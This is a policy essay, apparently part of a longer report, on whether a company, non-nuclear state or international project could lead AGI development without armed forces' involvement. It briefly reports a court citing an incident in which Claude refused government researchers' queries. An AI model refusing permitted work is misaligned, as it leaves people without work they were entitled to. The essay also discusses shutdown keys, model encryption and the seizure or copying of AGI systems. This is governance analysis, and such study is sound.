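A leader that cannot defend itself is a tempting target, so disarming could backfire. In the earlier example of a losing state, a rival that saw a 50 per cent chance of subordination would attack only if the chance of starting a wider war was below 37.5 per cent. If attacking an armed leader carries a 40 per cent chance of a wider war, the rival holds back. Disarming could lower that chance below 37.5 per cent, and the rival would then attack.

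Now suppose the leader is unarmed. The rival puts the chance of subordination at only 10 per cent, but it also thinks an attack is only 5 per cent likely to start a wider war. It attacks, because with a 10 per cent chance of subordination it would accept a war risk of up to about 6 per cent. At a war risk of 5 per cent, it would leave the project alone only if it put the chance of subordination below about 8 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem, which is that giving up weapons makes a leader both less threatening and less risky to attack.

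An attacker might prefer to capture the project intact. If a nuclear-armed state stole the trained model or occupied the country that held it, that state would have both AGI and an arsenal, and the project would have helped cause the outcome it was meant to prevent.

One reply is that an ally could protect the leader. But if the ally's protection includes nuclear weapons, rivals may not regard the leader as unarmed. Another is that the leader could make seizure less attractive by sharing what AGI produces. Forethought recommends giving countries outside a multilateral project major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. It thinks countries that expect a world government might otherwise steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. Sharing would help with a rival that mainly wants medicines and economic growth, but one that fears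 domination would still wonder whether the benefits and the respect for its sovereignty would continue once the leader no longer needed its goodwill.

The proposal fails if a government seizes the first mover. A company that commands no arsenal but is based in a nuclear-armed state could be seized by its host government, and a project in a non-nuclear state could be seized by a foreign power. A ban on use by armed forces would prevent neither, and could even provoke the host government to seize the company. A government has less reason to take over a company whose systems it can already use for defence, so a company might avoid seizure by allowing that use, though it would then give up part of what made it unarmed.

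### Would it be accountable?

Forethought objects strongly to letting a company hold this much power. Corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has never been tested at it. Either the chief executive or the company's normal system of governance would probably control a private AGI. If the chief executive controlled it, autocracy would be likely. Under normal governance, the chief executive might outwit the board, conspire with it or ignore it. Even if the system worked perfectly, the largest shareholders would have ultimate control, and they probably represent a small fraction of society.

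By contrast, an elected government has a legitimate claim to political power and long experience with checks on that power. Forethought considers the number of people represented especially important. Going from one person in charge to a system that represents 100 million people is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more order of magnitude.

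Forethought thinks the possibility of an accidental world government makes a coalition of democracies more desirable, because the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian, though it does not claim that such a coalition would be best overall. The United States would presumably belong to the coalition, so the first mover would have at least one nuclear-armed host. Although Forethought's work helps show why a company is easier to check, it therefore favours something close to the opposite of an unarmed first mover.

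Katzke and Futerman's point about secrecy suggests a reply. The few officials who ran a secret state project might be no easier for voters to control than a chief executive. A company that sells its products openly at least has customers, competitors and regulators watching it. But officials in a democracy can lose their jobs at the next election, while other shareholders cannot vote out a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

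Accountability is much less of a problem for a non-nuclear democracy. By Forethought's measure, a country of 18 million people, about the population of the Netherlands, would achieve more than seven of the eight orders of magnitude. It would still make decisions for billions of people who could not vote in its elections, as would the United States.

However, many non-nuclear states are not democracies, and their citizens do not always want democracy. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. Choosing a first mover because it lacks weapons could therefore mean choosing one with worse political institutions.

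The objection from accountability shows that having no arsenal is not enough to make a company a safe choice. The requirement for a non-nuclear host is still compatible with accountability if the host is a democracy whose government controls the project. A ban on military use is compatible too, since voters can support one through the laws their representatives pass.

### What if an armed rival wins?

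If careful developers avoid military access and others do not, a less careful and better-armed developer may reach AGI first. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy expected several states to seek a strategic advantage from AGI, and one company's refusal to work with an army would not change those states' minds. A project without military access might also make the race more dangerous by adding another competitor, as the five-team example showed.

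Whether this is a good reason to accept military access depends on how much worse an armed victory would be than an unarmed one. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it accepts military access and 40 per cent if it refuses, and that a rival's victory is worth 0 and the project's own unarmed victory is worth 1. Refusing is better only if the project's victory with military access would be worth less than two-thirds. If refusing cut the chance of winning to 10 per cent, that victory would have to be worth less than one-sixth. Someone who fears a coup or a preventive war might refuse in the first case, but would need a very pessimistic view of the project's own armed forces to refuse in the second.

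The reply is that an unarmed leader calms its rivals. That could change these odds, since a rival that feels safer may slow down. But this works only if the rival notices the restraint and believes it will last. Otherwise, the project gives up part of its chance of winning without slowing the rival.

The strength of this objection depends on what the first mover has to give up. The objection has little force against the requirement not to command an arsenal, because no AI company needs its own missiles to compete. It is stronger against refusing military customers, since a company that does so can lose revenue and its government's support. It would be strongest against requiring a non-nuclear host country, which would exclude every developer based in the United States or China, including all of today's leaders.

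## Can a company lead while keeping armed forces out?

A leading AI company that stays in the United States or China will still be based in a heavily armed country, but it can try to keep armed forces from using its systems. To do so, it may have to refuse the government that writes its laws, and even the best-developed plan for a private first mover does not solve this problem.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

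In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, with shares on sale to people and governments worldwide. He regards today's industry as an imperfect version of this model, so he also treats the model as a reason to resist nationalisation.

In his fullest example, an American company called AGI Corp leads the field. Foreign governments, including those the United States considers rivals, can buy shares, up to perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Each share carries one, ten or 1,000 votes. Anyone might buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Founders might receive some of the 1,000-vote shares.

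Share classes with different voting rights could leave a large investor with little influence. Suppose 90 per cent of the shares carry one vote each, 9.9 per cent carry ten and 0.1 per cent carry 1,000. The owners of the 0.1 per cent would have about 35 per cent of the votes. A rival state that bought a fifth of the company, all in one-vote shares, would have about 7 per cent.

The host government would still make the rules. It could stop AGI Corp from selling a dangerous system, suspend work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, and vet technical staff to keep out spies. It could also subsidise the company or hinder its competitors. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

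Bostrom suggests ways to make these promises harder to break. AGI Corp could keep some of its data centres and trained models abroad. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to send messages, the data centres would shut down once any six countries stopped.

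### How it compares with a national project

A project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States from ownership and influence. Bostrom also compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and foreigners had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership is only slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

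The difference is small, and it concerns who owns shares more than who controls the company. Bostrom acknowledges that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Extra votes for founders would concentrate control further, and people too poor to own shares would have no direct vote. His figure of 95.8 per cent is a good argument against calling an American state project inclusive, but it doesn't show that a company would be much better.

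Bostrom's argument about racing is more relevant to an unarmed first mover. He thinks rivals would have weaker reasons to race against AGI Corp than against a Manhattan-style project or a company with a few private owners, because they could share in AGI Corp's profits and vote on its plans. Their political and business elites might also own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose sabotage.

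In the first game described earlier, owning shares in the rival's company might raise a state's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1. To hold back, the state would then need to believe there was a one-half chance that its rival would too, down from two-thirds. But the shares are worth this much only if the winner keeps paying dividends to countries it could now dominate.

Bostrom concedes that a chance to invest is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their AGI projects today. Even if they trusted the United States to respect their shares, they might fear that it would restrict exports of its best systems and leave them dependent or weak. He hopes investment would make their projects smaller or less urgent, and thinks it might persuade them to step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

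### Military access in Bostrom's model

Bostrom does not propose keeping armed forces out. He expects AGI to help with military planning, drones, weapons research and cyberattacks even if nobody designs it for war, and he thinks a host government would plausibly want "full access" to the most capable technology. He compares AI companies with arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, which are privately owned but work under close state control. His five appendices cover ownership, investor protection and law but include no limit on military use, so under his model China could own a fifth of a company that supplied the American armed forces.

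The system of foreign keys could in principle deter a government from seizing AGI for its army. But an army would be reluctant to rely on data centres that foreigners could switch off, and a government that had copied the trained model could run it elsewhere.

In the last appendix, Bostrom argues that property law protects foreign participants better than treaties do. The United States and Britain agreed during the Second World War to keep sharing atomic technology after the war, but Congress ended the sharing in 1946. The US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. These protections may protect an investor's money, but they would not keep AGI away from the armed forces, because a government could take the system and pay for it.

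Most published criticism concerns other matters. Wei Dai, who says he turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because of the danger from AI, objects in a comment on Bostrom's paper that the model would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax enormous gains more heavily. Another commenter would accept the model only if the companies put most of the investment into safety research and existing owners gave up much of their voting power. Other critics doubt that any government could credibly promise not to seize a company this valuable.

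### What a host government can do

Bostrom lists many of the powers that the US government has over arms makers and could use on an AI company. China has equivalents for most of them.

| Lever | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Buying power | The Pentagon can insist on its own terms or exclude a supplier | State bodies and state-owned companies can do the same |
| Compulsory orders | The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first | The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work |
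| Control over staff | Officials grant the security clearances needed for secret work | Communist Party committees operate inside large companies, and officials can stop people from leaving the country |
| Export law | Arms-export rules, known as ITAR, limit what companies can share with foreigners | A list of controlled technologies has included some recommendation algorithms since 2020 |
| Ownership | A federal committee, CFIUS, can block foreign investments. Congress could authorise nationalisation, with compensation | State bodies own small "golden shares" with board seats in some technology firms, including a ByteDance subsidiary |

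The reach of the Defense Production Act is unclear. An order to sell the Pentagon an existing model would be much like an order for steel, but an order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be harder to justify.

The United States and China differ most in their courts. When President Truman seized America's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, their owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. An American AI company could hope for a similar ruling if the government seized it without authorisation from Congress. A Chinese company would have little chance of beating its government in court on a matter of national security.

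### The terms that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows how some of these powers work in practice. The company never tried to exclude the armed forces altogether. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts and describes most of them as undisputed.

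Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have told a foreign government whether Claude was controlling weapons.

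In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

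Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

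Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

Losing the Pentagon's business was probably the smaller part of Anthropic's punishment. The company argued in court that the government's measures could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). That would be at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. So even if a company can afford to give up its own military contracts, it may not be able to afford losing every customer that has them.

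### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026).

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act was revealing, because the government would have been treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days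 before calling it a danger.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April refused to suspend the other designation. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

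The rulings differ partly because they rest on different laws. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority concluded that this did not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

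According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude refused to help researchers at a government agency with their queries. In the other, Anthropic told the Pentagon that an operation it might carry out would break the company's terms. The Pentagon said that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Lin had given much less weight to what appears to be the same refusal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

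The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a response to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. If the majority was right, a company could avoid the label by accepting the Pentagon's terms but not by keeping quiet.

A company that wants to limit military use can write the limits into a contract, but they are hard to enforce if the company cannot see what its customer is doing. It could instead train the model to refuse certain tasks, but the D.C. Circuit majority treated the way Anthropic trained Claude as part of the risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

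### Where the dispute stands

The California injunction still blocks the broader measures, including the ban on all business with contractors. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was rapidly moving its classified work to other models.

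On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing because it thinks the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

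Other parts of the state can still use Anthropic's technology. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to vetted public-sector teams on an Amazon cloud service for the US government. Approved customers can use it there for work covered by arms-export rules. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, had already used an earlier version to review eight working systems in 12 days. Although the Pentagon may have excluded Anthropic, the company still falls some way short of keeping armed forces out.

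### Should companies decide?

The government mainly argues that a company has no right to make military decisions. When Trump announced his ban, he wrote that deciding how the military fights belongs to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a war's funding, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a company that forbids a lawful operation is making national policy without a public mandate.

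In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more practical version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier the armed forces depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders cannot be sure the product will work when they need it. Judge Gregory Katsas took a similar view for the D.C. Circuit majority. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), he considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology.

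In his public refusal, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic claimed a right to set general conditions for the sale of its product, which is a much narrower claim than a right to direct a war.

Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that AI developers will be less willing to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. They also pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before issuing the formal determination.

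The argument from democracy is convincing against a company that wants to approve each operation, but less so against a supplier that states a few conditions in advance, since officials can buy from someone else. It does not justify punishing the company's other customers. "All lawful uses" is a strong protection only if the law is adequate and officials obey it, and officials planning a coup would not feel bound by the law.

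Congress could settle much of this by writing the limits itself. Elected representatives would then make the decision, and every supplier would work under the same rules.

### What the other companies allow

None of the five leading American developers has a policy of refusing military work. Google came closest in 2018. After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, it decided not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and the programme grew into the targeting system that the Pentagon uses today.

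| Company | Changes in policy | Stated limits on military use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed its general ban on military use in January 2024. Published national security principles on 8 July 2026 | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions |
| Google | Dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 | General commitments to human oversight and international law |
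| Meta | Opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024 | Llama's licence prohibited other military uses |
| xAI | Launched Grok for Government and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 | Announced no specific bans with the contract |
| Anthropic | Allowed some intelligence work from 2024. Refused "all lawful uses" in February 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

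These are the companies' public positions, and their contracts may contain other terms, such as the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth ordered.

OpenAI's limits closely resemble those Anthropic refused to drop. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they apply to OpenAI's existing contracts with the Pentagon. The two companies may have been treated differently because OpenAI's classified deal also permits all lawful uses, so its limits may mostly cover things that officials already consider unlawful. In that case, the limits might do little to restrain the armed forces if the law changed. OpenAI says that companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

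Meta's position was also hard to enforce because a company that publishes its models cannot keep any army from using them. Anyone could download Llama, and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted an early version for military use, despite the licence.

### Why a leader would find it harder to refuse

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with exclusion and compulsion, and chose exclusion. This is some evidence that an American company can refuse its government's terms and survive. But the Pentagon could do without Claude because several other companies had similar models and were willing to sell them.

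A company with a clear lead would be much harder to replace. If only its system could find an enemy's submarines, the government would have far more reason to use the Defense Production Act or ask Congress to nationalise the company. The government stayed interested in Mythos while fighting Anthropic in court, which suggests that officials value capability enough to overlook a lot.

Competition between companies would not keep the armed forces out either. Bostrom observes that if one of several AGI companies declines to make a harmful product, another may make it instead. If several companies were at a similar stage, the armed forces could buy from the most willing one. The state would have its strongest motive to take the technology if a single company led and refused to sell it.

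A company's refusal to give the armed forces access to its AGI could last if the government accepted it, for example because Congress had passed a law limiting what the armed forces could do with AGI. A later Congress could repeal that law, and foreign governments would know that.

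## Could a non-nuclear state or an international project get there first?

A first mover outside the United States and China would not have to refuse military access to a superpower that governs it. It would still need chips, researchers and money, and most of the chips are in those two countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else.

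Some of that 18 per cent is foreign only in location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely, so a machine's users may not be in the country where it is located. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are abroad.

### What the candidates have

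AI computing power is often measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, China at 231,000, and the other six G7 members at 79,000 combined. (This is Adrien Abecassis, not the David Abecassis who criticised MAIM.) These figures are useful for comparing countries but far too low as totals. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its computing power, so China probably had about 2 million.

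The table below gives a leading supercomputer or announced data centre plans for smaller states. The supercomputer speeds come from Balci (2026), *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, and are in petaflops, a measure of calculations per second. For comparison, Germany's Jupiter runs at about 1,000 petaflops. The gigawatt figures for announced data centres come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and most of those data centres do not exist yet.

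| State | Compute | Leading developers | Position in chip supply | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 H100-equivalents | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Designs most AI chips, and makes key software and equipment | Its own |
| China | 231,000 H100-equivalents | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Makes some AI chips, mainly at Huawei | Its own |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, 145 petaflops | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks | Materials, silicon wafers and equipment | Relies on America's |
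| South Korea | SSC-24, 106 petaflops. 4 GW announced | LG, Naver, Upstage | SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory | Relies on America's |
| Germany | Jupiter, 24,000 chips | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs | Mirrors and lasers for Dutch lithography machines | Hosts and relies on America's |
| Netherlands | ISEG2, 202 petaflops | None near the frontier | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Hosts and relies on America's |
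| Canada | 3.6 GW announced | Cohere | Minor | Relies on America's |
| United Arab Emirates | First 0.2 GW of a planned 5 GW | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | A buyer. An Abu Dhabi fund owns most of GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips | No public guarantee from an ally |
| Saudi Arabia | Shaheen III, 123 petaflops. 3.5 GW announced | Humain | A buyer | A pact with Pakistan, of unclear scope |

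None of the seven non-nuclear states has a frontier AI developer, and five of them rely on American nuclear weapons. The United Arab Emirates has the weakest connection to nuclear weapons, although American and French forces have bases there. It is also a federation of monarchies, so voters could not hold a first mover there to account.

### How far away a frontier training run is

The UAE is probably the best placed on hardware. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes a site near Abu Dhabi with room for 5 gigawatts of data centres. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that they were almost finished in October, but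 The National's article describes their progress as unclear. Everything beyond the first phase is only planned.

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, has estimated what a project outside the two superpowers would need to reach the frontier. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts it at about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100, and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power over four years. He says his numbers might be off by a lot, but he is reasonably confident about the order of magnitude. Measured against them, the leading non-American efforts look like this:

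| Hardware | Share of Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Jupiter in Germany, 24,000 chips | 0.8% |
| First 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi | 3–4% |
| Five planned European "gigafactories", 100,000 chips each | 17% |
| All of Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 17–20% |
| The full Abu Dhabi campus, 5 gigawatts | 83–100% |

A single training run requires much less than a four-year programme. If the number of chips scales with power, the first 200 megawatts would support about 100,000 to 120,000 Blackwell chips, worth about $10 billion at Leicht's prices. Abecassis and colleagues cite a projection that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and the leading training run $1.1 billion. By that standard, the UAE could attempt one frontier-scale run as soon as the first phase opened. But the projection is probably too low, since Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single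 cluster. A developer also needs far more computing power for experiments than for the final run.

The computing capacity the project would have to match is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that pace, the new capacity sold would grow about fortyfold during the four years of Leicht's project.

The larger problem is that the UAE would not control its own machines. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as part of an agreement between the two governments. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, and the chips need American export licences. An AGI developed there would most likely belong to an American company.

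That building would also be a target. In April 2026, a month after Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, an Iranian military video mentioned Stargate UAE by name. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE has since decided to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Each site will need its own power connection and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, is still optimistic about the region's role in AI. But a country that needs foreign air defences to protect its data centres would struggle to stay neutral between the powers that supply them.

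### The leverage of lithography and memory

Several non-nuclear states make things that the leaders cannot do without. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. Two South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed next to a processor to feed it data.

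Refusing to sell new lithography machines would limit how many chip factories a country could build, but its existing factories would keep running. A memory embargo would hurt sooner, because every new AI chip needs memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

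Leicht would use these products as a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the project, the project's members would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. The threat is aimed partly at Nvidia, which has a lot of influence in Washington and would lose its business without these supplies. Leicht thinks the threat might work because Americans would expect the project to fail anyway, and would rather tolerate it than risk their own supply chain.

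The United States has strong leverage of its own. ASML's light sources come from a subsidiary in California, and Washington has already used that kind of dependence to restrict the company's sales to China. One American firm, Micron, also makes high-bandwidth memory. CNAS (2026) says the scarcity of chips gives the United States more leverage over who gets them. That scarcity should also strengthen the memory makers, so each side could seriously harm the other.

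American military protection may matter more than any of this. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, partly because they need security guarantees. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons largely because American ones protect them, and that protection gives Washington leverage over the states best able to resist American pressure.

Suppliers could instead use their leverage to gain some control over an American project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats they could make, including withholding equipment, supplying China, and banning their citizens from working on American AI. These threats might not need to be very credible if the suppliers asked for little. This seems a better use of their position, because a supplier can delay someone else's AGI much more easily than it can build its own.

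### CERN for AI

A shared public laboratory for AI is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Under its founding convention, signed in 1953, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements". Britain signed the convention a year after testing a nuclear bomb, and France stayed a member after its first nuclear test in 1960. Nuclear-armed states can therefore belong to a laboratory that does no military work.

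CERN's governance would also suit an unarmed first mover. Each member state has one vote on the council, and most decisions need a simple or two-thirds majority, so the nuclear-armed members have no special veto. CERN's accelerators cross the border between France and Switzerland, and agreements with both governments protect its premises. But CERN has no army and could not stop France from taking them over.

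France has no reason to try to use CERN for military work, because a particle accelerator is of little use to an army. The members therefore give up almost nothing by accepting the ban on such work. They would be much more tempted to use an AGI laboratory for it. CERN's convention also requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and an AGI laboratory that followed this rule would open its system to every army in the world. If it kept the system secret instead, outsiders would find it harder to check that nobody was using it for military work. CERN never had to choose between secrecy and openness, so it is weak evidence that a similar ban would hold for AGI.

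### The Intelsat model

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, so neither CERN nor the Manhattan Project is the right comparison. They prefer Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the votes. In 1973, a permanent agreement replaced this temporary arrangement and reduced American control.

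Forethought's 2026 proposal applies this to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries and companies could buy shares. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. The arrangement would expire by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first.

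The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone and nothing could pass without it. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the system and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States might be able to meet the first requirement alone. Companies and individuals could own shares but not vote. If they bought the 23 per cent of shares open to new investors, and the rules counted only shares with votes, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States would then need only the agreement of five other founders.

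Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. To guard against an American takeover, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If feasible, the project would also encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to decrypt it. These measures would protect the model better than a promise would, but it has to be decrypted while it runs, so soldiers who controlled a data centre might be able to copy it. Shutting the data centre down afterwards would not recover the copy.

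This project would have at least two nuclear-armed members, and six of the other seven founders rely on American protection. The exception is New Zealand, which has kept nuclear-armed ships out of its ports since the 1980s. Forethought aims to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence, which is different from keeping it away from armed states, though it expects a project with a large lead to face less pressure to develop dangerous military uses. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not agree to that.

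*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies from allied countries. Neither plan would do much to reassure China, which would see its main rival pooling resources with allies.

### A single global project

A more radical solution is to let only one institution in the world develop advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium for this role. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI systems.

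The member states would control MAGIC together. Whatever its voting rules, either the United States or China could prevent it from starting, because a moratorium without either of them would be nearly useless. *Taking control* (2023) describes the hardware as an isolated network in closed-off facilities with national-security levels of protection. A global cap on computing power would prevent anyone else from training a competing system and would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. But a state that seized the facilities would get MAGIC's computers along with the model, and the guards would not be able to stop the host country's army.

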